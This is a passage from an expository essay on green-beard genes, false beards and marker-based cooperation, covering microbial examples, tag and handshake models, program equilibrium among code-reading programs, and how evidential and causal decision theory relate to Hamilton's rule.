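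In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) consider *csaA* an imperfect example because it does not vary in nature, so cells cannot use it to tell one natural strain from another. Gardner and West's theory predicts this lack of variation, because a gene that helps recognized carriers should spread until every individual has it. Its carriers then appear to help indiscriminately.

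Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues studied a pair of linked genes that do vary. *tgrC1* produces a marker on the cell surface, and *tgrB1* produces a receptor that binds to matching markers. To test whether the receptor controls altruism, they made one strain whose receptor was always active and another with no receptor. They mixed each with an equal number of ordinary cells and counted the spores, adjusting for the smaller number of cells from each strain in a mixture.

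| Altered strain | Its own spores, compared with growing alone | Ordinary cells' spores, compared with growing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Receptor always active | No significant change | 24% more |
| No receptor | More than seven times as many | 24% fewer |

Cells with the always-active receptor gathered in the parts of the tower that become the stalk, while cells without a receptor mostly avoided those parts. Cells without a receptor exploited only partners with a matching marker. This was true of both marker versions tested. The marker therefore determines which cells cooperate, and the receptor determines whether a cell helps form the stalk.

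The evidence for altruism is incomplete because the cells with the always-active receptor helped their partners without producing significantly fewer spores themselves. Neither alteration is known from natural strains. Cells without a receptor produce very few spores on their own, which probably explains why they do not persist.

Two amoebae with matching *tgr* genes are more like the philosophical twins than two yeast cells are, because each has a specific marker and responds to the other's. But the marker and the response depend on different genes, so a cell can lose one and keep the other, as the strain without a receptor did.

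### Bacteria that exchange membranes

When two myxobacteria, which are soil bacteria, touch, they can briefly fuse their outer membranes and share the proteins and fats in them about equally. Pathak, Wei and colleagues (2013), in *Molecular Recognition by a Polymorphic Cell Surface Receptor Governs Cooperative Behaviors*, showed that the surface protein TraA, which both cells use, determines which cells fuse. A second protein, TraB, is also necessary but does not determine the choice of partner.

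Pathak and colleagues labelled cells from 17 natural strains with fluorescent dyes and tested 213 combinations of donor and recipient. The strains fell into five groups that exchanged material only among themselves, although exchange within the largest group was patchy. In all 94 pairs of strains tested in both directions, exchange either went both ways or did not happen. When they gave a laboratory strain the *traA* gene of another species, it began to exchange material with that species.

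Another experiment used cells that could not move because they lacked certain proteins. These cells started to move after contact with donors that had the proteins, but only if both carried the same version of *traA*.

The evidence for recognition is therefore strong, but the exchange is not always beneficial. Some strains that cannot move stop mobile cells with the same version of *traA* from spreading. Pathak and colleagues did not measure how much an exchange reduces the number of offspring each cell produces.

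Of the known cases, *csaA* and *traA* come closest to a twin that recognises a twin, because each cell responds to the same protein that it displays. The bacteria that carry *traA* have an easier problem than the twins in one respect, because a cell can give up membrane material only if its partner has the machinery to exchange it. Neither cell can therefore take without giving at that moment. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent could defect while her copy helped, and her only reason to think this will not happen is that the two are similar.

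### Why most examples are microbes

Microbes often reproduce without sex, so their genes are reshuffled less often and a marker is more likely to stay linked to the helping behavior. A single microbial protein can also do several jobs, like the one *csaA* encodes. In animals, a marker and a social response usually involve separate organs and many genes. The fire ant's block of genes stays together because part of the chromosome is inverted, which mostly prevents recombination.

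Green-beard genes are also easier to study in microbes. Once every member of a species has a green beard, researchers can't observe the discrimination because no members lack the gene. A microbiologist can delete the gene from some cells and see whether the others still cooperate with them, which is much harder to do in a large animal. Green beards in animals may therefore be more common than the list of examples suggests.

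This list may include too many examples. According to *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, for most proposed helping green beards there is little evidence that they explain which individuals cooperate in nature. In *Greenbeard Genes*, Madgwick, Belcher and Wolf (2019) recommend dropping the cartoonish image of the beard and focusing on what Hamilton used it to explain, which is how altruism can benefit the gene that causes it.

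## False beards and what keeps a marker reliable

A marker can direct help to other helpers only if most of those who show it also help. False beards, which show the marker but don't help, make it less reliable. Biologists and computer scientists have proposed several mechanisms that might limit false beards, including close linkage between genes and a steady supply of new markers. The helping game shows what each would have to achieve.

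### From invasion to collapse

Suppose a large population contains three types of individual, who pair at random. True beards, a share x of the population, show the marker and help any partner who shows it. False beards, a share y, show the marker and never help. The rest have no marker and never help.

A true beard receives 2 when it meets another true beard, and pays 1 when it meets a marked partner of either kind. The average payoffs are therefore:

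- True beards: 2x − (x + y) = x − y
- False beards: 2x
- Unmarked: 0

False beards do better than true beards by x + y, the amount true beards lose by helping. This difference is positive in every possible mix, so true beards are never common enough to be safe.

True beards do better than the unmarked only while x exceeds y, that is, while more than half of the marked individuals are helpers. For other payoffs, the proportion of helpers among the marked must exceed c/b. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the marker's reliability in place of relatedness.

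The following run starts with 10% true beards and one false beard per thousand individuals, and adds the payoffs to the usual baseline of 2 offspring:

| Generation | True beards | False beards | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 16.8% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 37.1% | 1.9% | 61.0% |
| 28 | 62.9% | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| 33 | 40.5% | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| 40 | 1.9% | 94.3% | 3.8% |

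For 20 generations, the green beard seems to succeed. The share of true beards peaks in generation 28. It starts to fall while true beards are still doing better than unmarked individuals, because false beards are growing faster than both. From generation 33, false beards outnumber true beards, and true beards have fewer offspring than anyone else. By generation 45, fewer than one individual in a thousand is a true beard.

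Average fitness rises from 2.01 to about 2.5 and then falls back to 2. About 96% of the population still has the marker, but with almost no helpers left, it makes no difference to anyone's fitness, so selection does not remove it. Gardner considers this weakness the main reason to expect green beards to be rare.

### Tighter linkage and costlier markers

When the genes for the marker and for helping are tightly linked, sexual reproduction produces few false beards. But a mutation can still create one by disabling the gene for helping and leaving the marker intact.

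Once the mutation exists, its rarity does little to protect true beards. In a population of true beards, each true beard leaves 3 offspring and a rare false beard leaves 4, so the ratio of false to true grows by a third every generation. False beards that start at one in a million outnumber true beards in fewer than 50 generations, and those that start at one in a thousand take about half as long. Tight linkage can therefore postpone the collapse, perhaps for a long time in a small population where the right mutation seldom occurs, but it doesn't make true beards fitter than false ones.

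Another idea is that the marker should be a burden to produce or carry, which can keep signals honest in other settings. Under the handicap principle (summarised in Biernaskie 2018), an extravagant ornament such as a peacock's tail may be a reliable sign of quality because a low-quality male would not gain by faking it.

This reasoning is hard to apply to green beards. If the marker lowers the payoffs of true and false beards by the same amount k, false beards keep their whole advantage. The lower payoff also makes it harder for true beards to spread. Without false beards, their average payoff is x − k, so if k is 0.2, they do worse than the unmarked when they make up less than 20% of the population.

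A costly marker deters false beards only if its cost to them exceeds its cost to true beards by more than x + y. When nearly everybody has the marker, x + y is almost 1, the full cost of helping. The peacock's tail may meet a similar condition, because a weak male finds it harder to grow. But a false beard is not weaker than a true one, and since it avoids the cost of helping, it should find the marker easier to bear.

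Gardner and West think that several theories of human cooperation overlook this problem. The economist Robert Frank suggested in 1987 that cooperators differ from cheats in some characteristic others can observe, and later authors proposed smiling and laughter. Gardner and West object that these models don't explain why a cheat could not smile too. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* accepts this criticism of Frank's evolutionary model, in which cooperation is unstable once defectors can carry the marker. But it finds important differences between green beards and the account of emotions in Frank's book.

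### Replacing the marker

Helpers might also escape false beards by adopting a new marker whenever the old one fails. Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen modelled this in 2006 and called it "beard chromodynamics". In their model, one gene determines the colour of an individual's beard and another determines whether it helps others of its own colour. Defectors eventually take over any colour that becomes common, but by then helpers may be doing well with a different one.

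The individuals in that model lived in a spatially structured population. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, asked whether the same race could favour helpers in a finite population that mixes freely. Each individual has one of K colours and plays only with others of the same colour. Occasionally, an individual copies another, usually one with a higher payoff, or switches at random to a new combination of colour and behaviour.

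In one simulation, 50 red helpers lasted until red defectors appeared and replaced them. A lone blue helper among red defectors neither gains nor loses, because it has no other blue individuals to interact with. But if a few more blue helpers appear by chance, they benefit from each other and take over. Blue defectors then appear, and the cycle repeats.

Cooperation based on any one colour is temporary, so Traulsen and Nowak calculated when helpers are more common than defectors on average over time. If selection is weak and mutations are rare, the question is which type would do better in a population made up half of one and half of the other. In the helping game, there are two kinds of contest:

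- Against defectors of their own colour, helpers get 1 from each other and −1 from defectors, a total of 0. The defectors get 2 from helpers and 0 from each other, a total of 2.
- Against defectors of another colour, helpers get a total of 1 and defectors get 0.

If all changes of colour and behaviour are equally likely, there are K − 1 contests of the second kind for every one of the first. Helpers are ahead overall if K − 1 > 2, so the helping game needs at least four colours. The general condition is b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1), which approaches b > c as the number of colours grows.

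The assumption that colour and behaviour change together suits people who learn from each other better than it suits genes. Someone who has given up on cooperation among the reds might start again among the blues, changing both at once. With separate genes, that takes two simultaneous mutations. Traulsen and Nowak's formula for this case implies that if ten genetic "bits" determine the colour, one determines the behaviour, and each mutates once in a thousand generations, help must benefit the recipient about 200 times as much as it harms the helper. This ratio falls to a realistic level only if most mutations that affect behaviour also change the colour.

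Very large populations are a problem too, because they may always contain a few defectors of every colour, which would leave helpers no safe colour to move to.

Gardner and West argue that Jansen and van Baalen's model describes kin recognition rather than green beards, because the marker and the helping depend on different genes. In their reading, a shared colour is a sign of common ancestry. Kin recognition of this kind faces a problem called Crozier's paradox. Individuals with a common marker meet more partners who help them, so the most common marker spreads until everyone has it and it no longer distinguishes relatives from strangers. Gardner and West think the model's real achievement is to show that mutation can keep enough different markers in the population for kin recognition to work.

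### Agents that had to help their own kind

An influential computer model in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) seemed to show that markers could sustain cooperation without any such precautions. Each of its 100 agents had a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. In every generation, each agent met three others at random and helped those whose tags differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by 0.1 and increased the recipient's by 1.

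Each agent then compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent, and the higher scorer left an offspring with the same tag and tolerance, apart from occasional mutations. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped in 73.6% of their encounters.

The simulations went through a cycle. A cluster of agents with nearly the same tag would grow to about 75–80% of the population and do well because its members mostly helped each other. Their tolerance then drifted upwards. Eventually a mutant appeared whose tag was close enough to receive the cluster's help but whose tolerance was too low to return it. Its descendants replaced the old cluster, but they all inherited the mutant's tag, so they helped one another and the overall rate of helping recovered.

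Helping was less common when it was more expensive or when agents met fewer others:

| Cost of help worth 1 | Rate of helping | Meetings per generation (cost 0.1) | Rate of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.6% | 1 | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 2 | 4.3% |
| 0.4 | 60.1% | 3 | 73.6% |
| 0.5 | 24.7% | 6 | 78.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.2% | 10 | 79.2% |

Agents helped in only about a quarter of encounters when the cost of helping was 0.5, which makes the benefit twice the cost, as in the helping game.

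Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, found a more basic problem. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so an agent always had to help a partner with exactly the same tag. Up to 97% of the agents in a cluster had identical tags and so could not refuse to help one another. The mutants that replaced a cluster were false beards because they took help from the old cluster without returning it, but they still had to help descendants that inherited their tags.

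Roberts and Sherratt repeated the simulations with one change. They let tolerance fall very slightly below zero, and agents with negative tolerance helped nobody. The rate of helping dropped from 73.6% to 1.48%. They concluded that the original model had assumed cooperation between similar agents instead of explaining it.

In a reply on the same page, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod confirmed the result but argued that it depended on how often mutation produces agents that never help. When they made such mutations less frequent, cooperation could still emerge, though how much depended on the cost of helping, the number of meetings and other conditions. They agreed that defectors can invade any particular group, but said that new groups can form quickly enough to keep the average rate high. Their position resembles Traulsen and Nowak's, in that cooperation lasts in the population although it fails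 within every group. This result is weaker than the original paper's headline figure suggests, because that figure depended on a rule that barred the most damaging kind of cheat.

### Markers that are part of the help

The surest protection is a marker that an individual can't show without helping. In the three-type model, y is then always zero, so true beards average x and beat unmarked individuals no matter how rare true beards are. According to Gardner and West, the biologist David Haig suggested in 1996 that genes for cell adhesion could work this way, because the protein that recognises another cell also holds on to it. Several of the known microbial examples do work this way.

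Even so, such a marker may guarantee only a minimum amount of help. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) showed this in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population started with 3,600 copies of one program. An organism could make up to 100 donations in its life, and each donation used 5 units of its energy and gave a neighbour 50.

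The experimenters added instructions that chose the recipient in different ways and let evolution determine which ones the organisms used. Instructions that directed help to parents and offspring spread quickly. An instruction to help neighbours whose genomes were at least 85% similar did even better. Organisms in those populations used it about 90 times each, compared with fewer than 10 times for the kin instruction.

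Clune and colleagues next added a green-beard instruction, which helped only neighbours that also used it. To exclude ordinary false beards, the software ran each new organism in a separate test to check that it made a green-beard donation. The researchers expected this instruction to win because its targeting seemed perfect, but organisms kept using genetic similarity instead.

This happened because a single donation was enough to qualify. If everyone makes two, an organism that makes only one receives more than it gives, so selection pushes the number down to the minimum. Clune and colleagues confirmed this by raising the requirement to 25, 50 and then 100 donations. Each time, organisms evolved to give little more than required. When they had to make 100 donations to qualify, the green-beard instruction finally beat the others.

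Helping relatives or similar organisms does not need such a requirement. A slightly less generous mutant can exploit its closest relatives at first, but its descendants replace those relatives and soon differ too much from the more generous families to receive their help. The descendants can then get help only from each other, so the generous families outcompete them.

Clune and colleagues also made a marker that tracked generosity exactly. Organisms with this instruction helped only those that donated as many times as they did, as if each level of giving produced its own beard colour. Giving rose almost to the maximum and stayed there for thousands of generations. It also prevailed when offspring landed at random, so it did not depend on neighbours being related.

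Clune and colleagues contrast this with Jansen and van Baalen's finding that altruism becomes less stable as the link between colour and behaviour gets tighter. In their experiment, altruism was stable even though the link was perfect. They think the earlier model sustained altruism by constantly forming new groups that cheats had not yet reached, which is closer to kin selection. But they doubt that their own mechanism exists in nature, because each mutation would have to change an organism's generosity, its marker and its choice of partners at the same time and to match. They also note that the known green beards mostly involve yes-or-no acts, such as binding to another cell or killing a queen, where giving slightly less is hardly possible.

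### The secret handshake

Players without a visible marker can use a signal instead. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson considered a population stuck in a stable but inferior pattern of behaviour. A mutant appears that gives a signal, at no loss to itself, and looks for the same signal from its partner. It tries the better pattern with partners who give the signal and behaves like everyone else towards those who don't. Later writers call the signal a secret handshake.

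Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. In a population that always plays B, nobody gains by switching to A alone. But a mutant can spread if it gives a signal, plays A with others that give the signal, and plays B with everyone else. It gets 2 from its own kind and 1 from strangers, the same as everyone else gets from them. An impostor that gives the signal but plays B gets nothing from a true signaller, which plays A. The signal is safe in this game because each player does best by matching its partner.

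In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the handshake works only at first. Mutants that defect against strangers and help fellow signallers can invade a population of defectors, as true beards do. But an impostor now gets 2 from a true signaller instead of 1, so Robson concluded that the better outcome is temporary. If the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can be stable, and Robson thought that with the handshake it would inevitably evolve in the end.

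### A team that won by recognising itself

In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton used a handshake to win a rerun of Robert Axelrod's tournament for computer programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one program defected, it earned 5 and its partner earned nothing. The organisers added random errors that sometimes turned a cooperative move into a defection, and they let researchers enter more than one program.

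Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, describe how their entry worked. Each program began every match with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent did, and compared the opponent's opening moves with the team's codes. What it did next depended on whom it had recognised:

- Two ordinary members cooperated for the rest of the match.
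- An ordinary member that met the team's leader kept cooperating while the leader defected.
- An ordinary member that met an outsider always defected.
- The leader played tit for tat against outsiders.

A long code is less likely to match an outsider's moves by accident, but it uses up more rounds and an error is more likely to spoil it. The team therefore borrowed error-correcting codes from communications engineering, which let a program recognise a teammate even if one of its opening moves came out wrong.

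Rogers and colleagues entered four teams of 28 programs. One of the teams' leaders won, with 13% more points than the best program from any other group. In *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grossman (2004) put the number of Southampton programs at 60 out of 223 entries. He reported that some of them took the first three places, while others, which had sacrificed their own scores, finished at the bottom.

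The sacrifice made sense only because the team wanted first place. A leader that exploits a teammate earns 5 points and the teammate earns 0, whereas they would earn 6 in total if both cooperated. Hamilton's rule counts total reproduction, so by that standard members of the same clone should have cooperated.

Errors also helped the team, because they disrupt cooperation based on reciprocity. Two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating against each other after a single mistake, but teammates that have recognised each other keep cooperating. In a test against 18 standard programs, with one move in ten going wrong, a leader with four teammates averaged 2.57 points per round, the teammates about 2.29 and the best outsider 2.22.

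Rogers and colleagues had considered impostors. A team program stopped cooperating with an opponent that gave an ordinary member's code and then defected too often. A false leader would have been more dangerous, because members kept cooperating with a leader that defected. The researchers gave the leader a separate code, which an outsider had little chance of learning because the outsider met each program only once.

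The code was therefore reliable because it was secret and the tournament did not last long enough for anyone to copy it. Rogers and colleagues also ran tests in which successful programs multiplied from one tournament to the next, and their team still usually won. But the programs didn't mutate, so no false leader could arise by starting to use the leader's code and receiving the same sacrifices. Rogers and colleagues left how teammates might exploit each other to later work.

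### Programs that read each other's code

A program can use its whole source code as the marker. In 1988, J. V. Howard described a program for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it is identical to its own. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program, and each program receives the text of both before it chooses. The rule is simple:

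- If the two texts are the same, help.
- Otherwise, defect.

In the helping game, two copies of this program get 1 each. Against any other program it gets 0 or 2, never the −1 for helping without being helped. If one player submits this program, the other can't do better than submit it too, because it defects against any other program, which then earns at most 0. Mutual help is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once.

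No false beard can exploit the program, because the marker contains the instruction to help. Deleting that instruction changes the text, so the original program no longer recognises it. This protection assumes that the program makes no random choices and that the text on display is the one that runs, since a player who could show one program and run another could get help without giving it.

Matching code isn't enough for cooperation, of course. Two copies of a program that always defects are just as alike, and they defect.

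Exact matching rejects partners that would have helped. A program with an extra space, a renamed variable or a comment behaves the same but has different text, so it and the original defect against each other. If a population contains ten such variants in equal numbers and pairs at random, programs meet their own variant only a tenth of the time, and their average payoff is 0.1 instead of 1. The variants would not stay equally common for long, because each one's payoff equals its share of the population. The most common variant grows fastest and eventually displaces the rest, just as a common marker spreads in Crozier's paradox.

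A programmer could make the comparison ignore spaces and variable names. But no general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, so some equivalent programs will still fail the test. A looser test, such as accepting any program that is 99% the same, would also accept a false beard that differs only in the line that determines whether it helps.

Later programs look for evidence of what the opponent will do instead of comparing texts. In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues described one, known as FairBot, that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will help it, and helps only if it finds one. Two FairBots help each other, which follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that both help, each would find it and help, so the statement that both help would be true. Under Löb's theorem, a formal system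 that can prove this kind of conditional can also prove the statement itself. The two programs can have different texts or be in different languages, and a defector can't exploit them as long as the proof system is sound. But each must be able to read the other's code and have enough computing power to find the proof.

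## Natural selection as a conditional expected value

Kinship, position and markers all affect selection in the same way, by changing how often each type meets helpers. In his 1994 paper, Skyrms pointed out that philosophers already had a formula for combining such meeting probabilities with payoffs. Richard Jeffrey had proposed it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) as a theory of rational choice, and evidential decision theory (EDT) uses it.

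### Savage's formula and Jeffrey's

The older formula comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Write F(A, B) for the payoff of playing A against a partner who plays B, and add up over everything the partner might play:

- Savage: U(A) = Σ pr(B) × F(A, B)
- Jeffrey: V(A) = Σ pr(B | A) × F(A, B)

Savage weights outcomes by pr(B), the probability that the partner does B, which is the same whichever of the agent's acts we evaluate. Jeffrey weights them by pr(B | A), the probability that the partner does B given that the agent does A. Applied to a population, pr(B) is the share of individuals who play B, and pr(B | A) is the share of A-players whose partner plays B. These shares are equal when pairing is random, so both formulas then give a type's average fitness, but only Jeffrey's does when pairing is not random.

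Skyrms illustrated this with two prisoners, Max and Moritz, who can each stay silent (cooperate) or talk (defect). The payoffs are the same as in his row of neighbours: 0.9 each if both stay silent, 0.6 each if both talk, and 1 for a lone talker, whose partner gets 0. Max thinks Moritz is as likely to stay silent as to talk, but also that there is a 90% chance Moritz will make the same choice as Max.

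| | Savage's formula | Jeffrey's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81 |
| Talking | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 |

Philosophers disagree about which column should guide Max, but in a population, the way individuals pair determines which column applies. If half the individuals cooperate and 90% of each type have a partner of their own type, cooperators average 0.81 offspring and defectors 0.64, and the cooperators' share rises from 50% to 56% in one generation. Savage's column would apply if individuals paired at random instead.

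### What correlated selection can favour

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better against every partner, as talking does better than silence. Under random pairing, selection eliminates dominated strategies. A dominated strategy and the one that dominates it face the same mix of partners, so the one with the higher payoff against each partner also has the higher average. This argument fails under correlated pairing because the two strategies face different mixes. Skyrms's first result was that selection can then carry a strictly dominated strategy to fixation, meaning that everyone plays it.

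His second result concerns perfect self-correlation, where everyone's partner is of the same type. Call a strategy strictly efficient if its players do better with each other than the players of any other strategy do with each other. Under perfect self-correlation, selection must fix such a strategy if anyone plays it at all. The proof is short:

1. Each type meets only itself, so the average fitness of type A is F(A, A), whatever the mix of types.
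2. If A is strictly efficient, F(A, A) is greater than F(B, B) for every other type B.
3. In each generation, the ratio of A-players to B-players is multiplied by F(A, A)/F(B, B), which is a constant greater than 1.
4. The ratio therefore grows without limit for every B, and A's share of the population tends to 1.

With Max and Moritz's payoffs the constant is 0.9/0.6, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows by half each generation.

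The proof assumes perfect self-correlation. Clones and programs that check each other's code come close to this, but most relatives don't. The proof also assumes that every type competes with the whole population. Clones that compete only with one another gain nothing from their efficiency.

### Ratifiability, for a prisoner and for a population

Jeffrey did not want his formula to recommend silence. Skyrms writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that Newcomb's problem and similar examples convinced Jeffrey that the best act does not always have the highest evidential value. In the second edition of his book (1983), Jeffrey therefore added the requirement that a decision be ratifiable, meaning that the chosen act still looks best by the probabilities the agent expects to have once she has finally decided on it.

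Skyrms made the idea precise by combining the two formulas. Let U(B | A) be the value of doing B, calculated with the probabilities that suit someone who has settled on A. Then A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. For Max, the values are:

| Max has settled on | Chance that Moritz is silent | Value of silence | Value of talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 90% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
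| Talking | 10% | 0.09 | 0.64 |

Of Max's two choices, only talking is ratifiable, because once he has settled on silence, he would do better to talk. Defecting is likewise the only ratifiable choice in every prisoner's dilemma, because both values in each row use the same chance that the partner cooperates, and defecting is better whatever that chance is.

Skyrms did not think this repair was very useful. To apply the test, one must first identify the facts that the agent's act cannot influence, and anyone who has done that can use Savage's formula instead. Also, in some problems no act is ratifiable. Skyrms imagined a mean demon who predicts the agent's act and arranges for it to turn out badly, so whichever act she settles on, the other looks better.

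The test can also fail to rule out cooperation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a prisoner's dilemma with a clone in which deciding on an act does not quite guarantee doing it. Suppose an agent has decided to cooperate but might slip, and whatever makes her slip would probably make her clone slip too. Her act is then evidence about the clone's act even after she has decided. By Jeffrey's formula, cooperating can still look better than defecting, in which case the decision to cooperate is ratifiable.

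Maynard Smith's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes random pairing, so in 1994 Skyrms replaced it with a variant of ratifiability to test stability in populations where pairing isn't random. A strategy passes if its players do better than the population's average whenever nearly everyone plays it. That average includes the payoffs that the rare players of other strategies get with the partners they actually have.

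This changes the result for cooperation. Let the payoffs be Max and Moritz's and let r be 0.8, the difference between their 90% and 10%. When 99% of the population cooperate, a cooperator's partner cooperates 99.8% of the time and a defector's partner 19.8% of the time. Cooperators average 0.90 and defectors 0.68, so cooperation passes. When 99% defect, cooperators average 0.72 and defectors 0.60, so defection fails. Max's test gave the opposite answer in both cases because it held a cooperator's partner fixed when he switched to defecting, whereas defectors in the population are less likely than cooperators to have a cooperating partner.

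The two tests also differ when there is no conflict of interest. In another of Skyrms's examples, a nice demon has predicted the agent's act and arranged a payoff for it, 1 for one act and 2 for the other. An act the demon did not predict yields nothing. Both acts are ratifiable, since an agent who has settled on either would expect to get nothing by switching. The result about efficient strategies implies that only the act that yields 2 can last in a population with perfect self-correlation.

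### Hamilton's correction

In his 2002 paper, Skyrms used the two formulas to clear up some confusion about inclusive fitness. Hamilton had described it as ordinary fitness with a correction for relatedness. Skyrms argued that the correction can only be the difference between the two expected values:

Hamilton's correction = Jeffrey's value − Savage's value

Take the helping game with a baseline of 2 offspring, 10% helpers, and pairs of full siblings:

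| | Savage's value | Correction | Jeffrey's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 1.2 | +0.9 | 2.1 |
| Non-helpers | 2.2 | −0.1 | 2.1 |

With two types, the correction for type A is the product of two differences:

[pr(A | A) − pr(A)] × [F(A, A) − F(A, B)]

The first bracket is how much more often A-players meet their own type than they would by chance. The second is their payoff from meeting their own type minus their payoff from meeting the other type. Helpers meet helpers 55% of the time instead of 10%, and they get 3 from meeting a helper and 1 from meeting a non-helper, so their correction is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. Non-helpers meet non-helpers 95% of the time instead of 90%, and they get 2 from meeting a non-helper and 4 from meeting a helper, so their correction is 0.05 × (−2) = −0.1.

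Under Savage's formula, helpers always do worse by c. The two corrections together add (0.45 + 0.05) × b = rb, so helpers do better overall when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule.

Skyrms also used the correction to explain why the two ways of counting offspring agree. Inclusive fitness subtracts the extra help a helper receives through non-random pairing and adds the weighted help it gives. For an average helper, these amounts are equal. As Skyrms put it, "The good I do you must be equal to the good you do me." Both are 0.9 here, so the total stays at 2.1. The equality holds only for averages, since a helper whose sibling happens not to help gives 2 and receives nothing.

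The identity is true because Skyrms defines the correction as whatever separates the two values. No observation could refute it, but it is useful for catching mistakes. In 1971, Hamilton had suggested a simple test for games between relatives, which was to add r times the partner's fitness to each payoff. For siblings in the helping game this works. Both acts come to 4.5 against a helper and 3 against a non-helper, so there is nothing to choose between them. Skyrms then tried it on clones with different payoffs:

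| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | 3 | 1 |
| Defector's payoff | 7 | 2 |
| Cooperator's payoff plus partner's | 6 | 8 |
| Defector's payoff plus partner's | 8 | 4 |

Clones meet only their own type, so cooperators always get 3 and defectors always get 2. The test wrongly implies that cooperating is better when most of the population defects and defecting is better when most cooperate, which would lead to a stable mixture. The error comes from multiplying r by the partner's whole payoff, when the correction depends on a difference between payoffs. If nearly everyone cooperates, Savage's value for defecting is 7 and the correction is 2 − 7 = −5, which gives the correct payoff of 2.

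### Should biologists imagine organisms as rational?

Biologists often predict what will evolve by asking what an organism would choose if it were rational and wanted as many offspring as possible. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification. In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (Sober, 1998), he argued that it misleads in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A rational player defects, since defecting is better whatever the partner does, but cooperation evolves if individuals interact with their own type often enough.

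Sober made this conclusion conditional on the dominance principle, under which a rational agent always avoids a strictly dominated act. He knew that some decision theorists reject the principle in Newcomb's problem, and he did not try to settle the matter.

In 2011 the philosopher Johannes Martens, Okasha's co-author on the model of organisms that meet in pairs, defended the heuristic, arguing that it predicts correctly in every relevant setting where cooperation can evolve. One way to guarantee this is to let the imagined chooser use Jeffrey's formula. If her probabilities are the real pairing proportions, her choices are always correct, but only because calculating her expected value is the same as calculating fitness, so a biologist who uses her to make a prediction has already calculated fitness.

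In later work, Martens kept Savage's formula and changed the payoffs. The chooser holds her partner's behaviour fixed, as a causal theorist would, but she wants to maximise her inclusive fitness instead of the number of her own offspring. In the helping game, she adds r times her partner's payoff to her own. Helping gains her 2r − 1 whether her partner helps or not, so it is dominant exactly when r is above 1/2. The dominance principle now gives the right prediction, and Sober's counterexample no longer applies.

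Martens limited this defence to games in which the payoffs add up. Max and Moritz's game doesn't qualify, because a partner's silence is worth 0.9 to a prisoner who stays silent and only 0.4 to one who talks. The values below are for a population with 10% cooperators and r = 0.8, where selection favours cooperation in both games.

| Imagined chooser | Helping game: help / defect | Max and Moritz: silent / talk |
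|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's formula, own payoff | 0.64 / 0.04 | 0.74 / 0.61 |
| Savage's formula, own payoff | −0.80 / 0.20 | 0.09 / 0.64 |
| Savage's formula, own payoff plus r times the partner's | 0.72 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 1.07 |

Only the chooser who uses Jeffrey's formula is right about both. The one who cares about her partner predicts that cooperators will decline in Max and Moritz's game whenever they make up less than about 31% of the population, but they increase from any starting point. Her predictions would be correct if she took her payoffs from the fitted version of Hamilton's rule, but those payoffs change as the population changes, so she would no longer have a fixed goal.

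Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, comes to a similar conclusion about the wider claim that organisms act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. Grafen derived a version of this claim in 2006, but it holds only approximately, and only if payoffs are additive. Other theorists then showed that social organisms could equally well appear to maximise many other quantities. *Inclusive Fitness as a Measure of Biological Utility* (2022) also questions whether inclusive fitness can play the role that utility does for a rational agent.

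Martens made a further exception for coercion and manipulation. If one animal forces another to help it, the second animal's behaviour depends on the first's, so an agent who treats her partner's behaviour as fixed will overlook the main effect of her own action.

Sober's objection therefore holds against an imaginary agent who follows the dominance principle and counts only her own offspring. It is weak against the heuristic in general, since biologists can choose whichever imaginary agent predicts best. But an agent chosen for her predictions cannot serve as evidence about how a rational agent would choose.

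### Causes and correlations in the two accountings

The two ways of counting offspring seem to match the two decision theories. Neighbour-modulated fitness counts the help an individual can expect to receive given its type, as EDT counts the good news an act brings. Inclusive fitness counts the effects an individual causes, as causal decision theory (CDT) does. In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* (2019), Martens argued that the resemblance matters. Most biologists regard the two methods as different descriptions of one causal process, but he thinks only inclusive fitness identifies the causes unambiguously.

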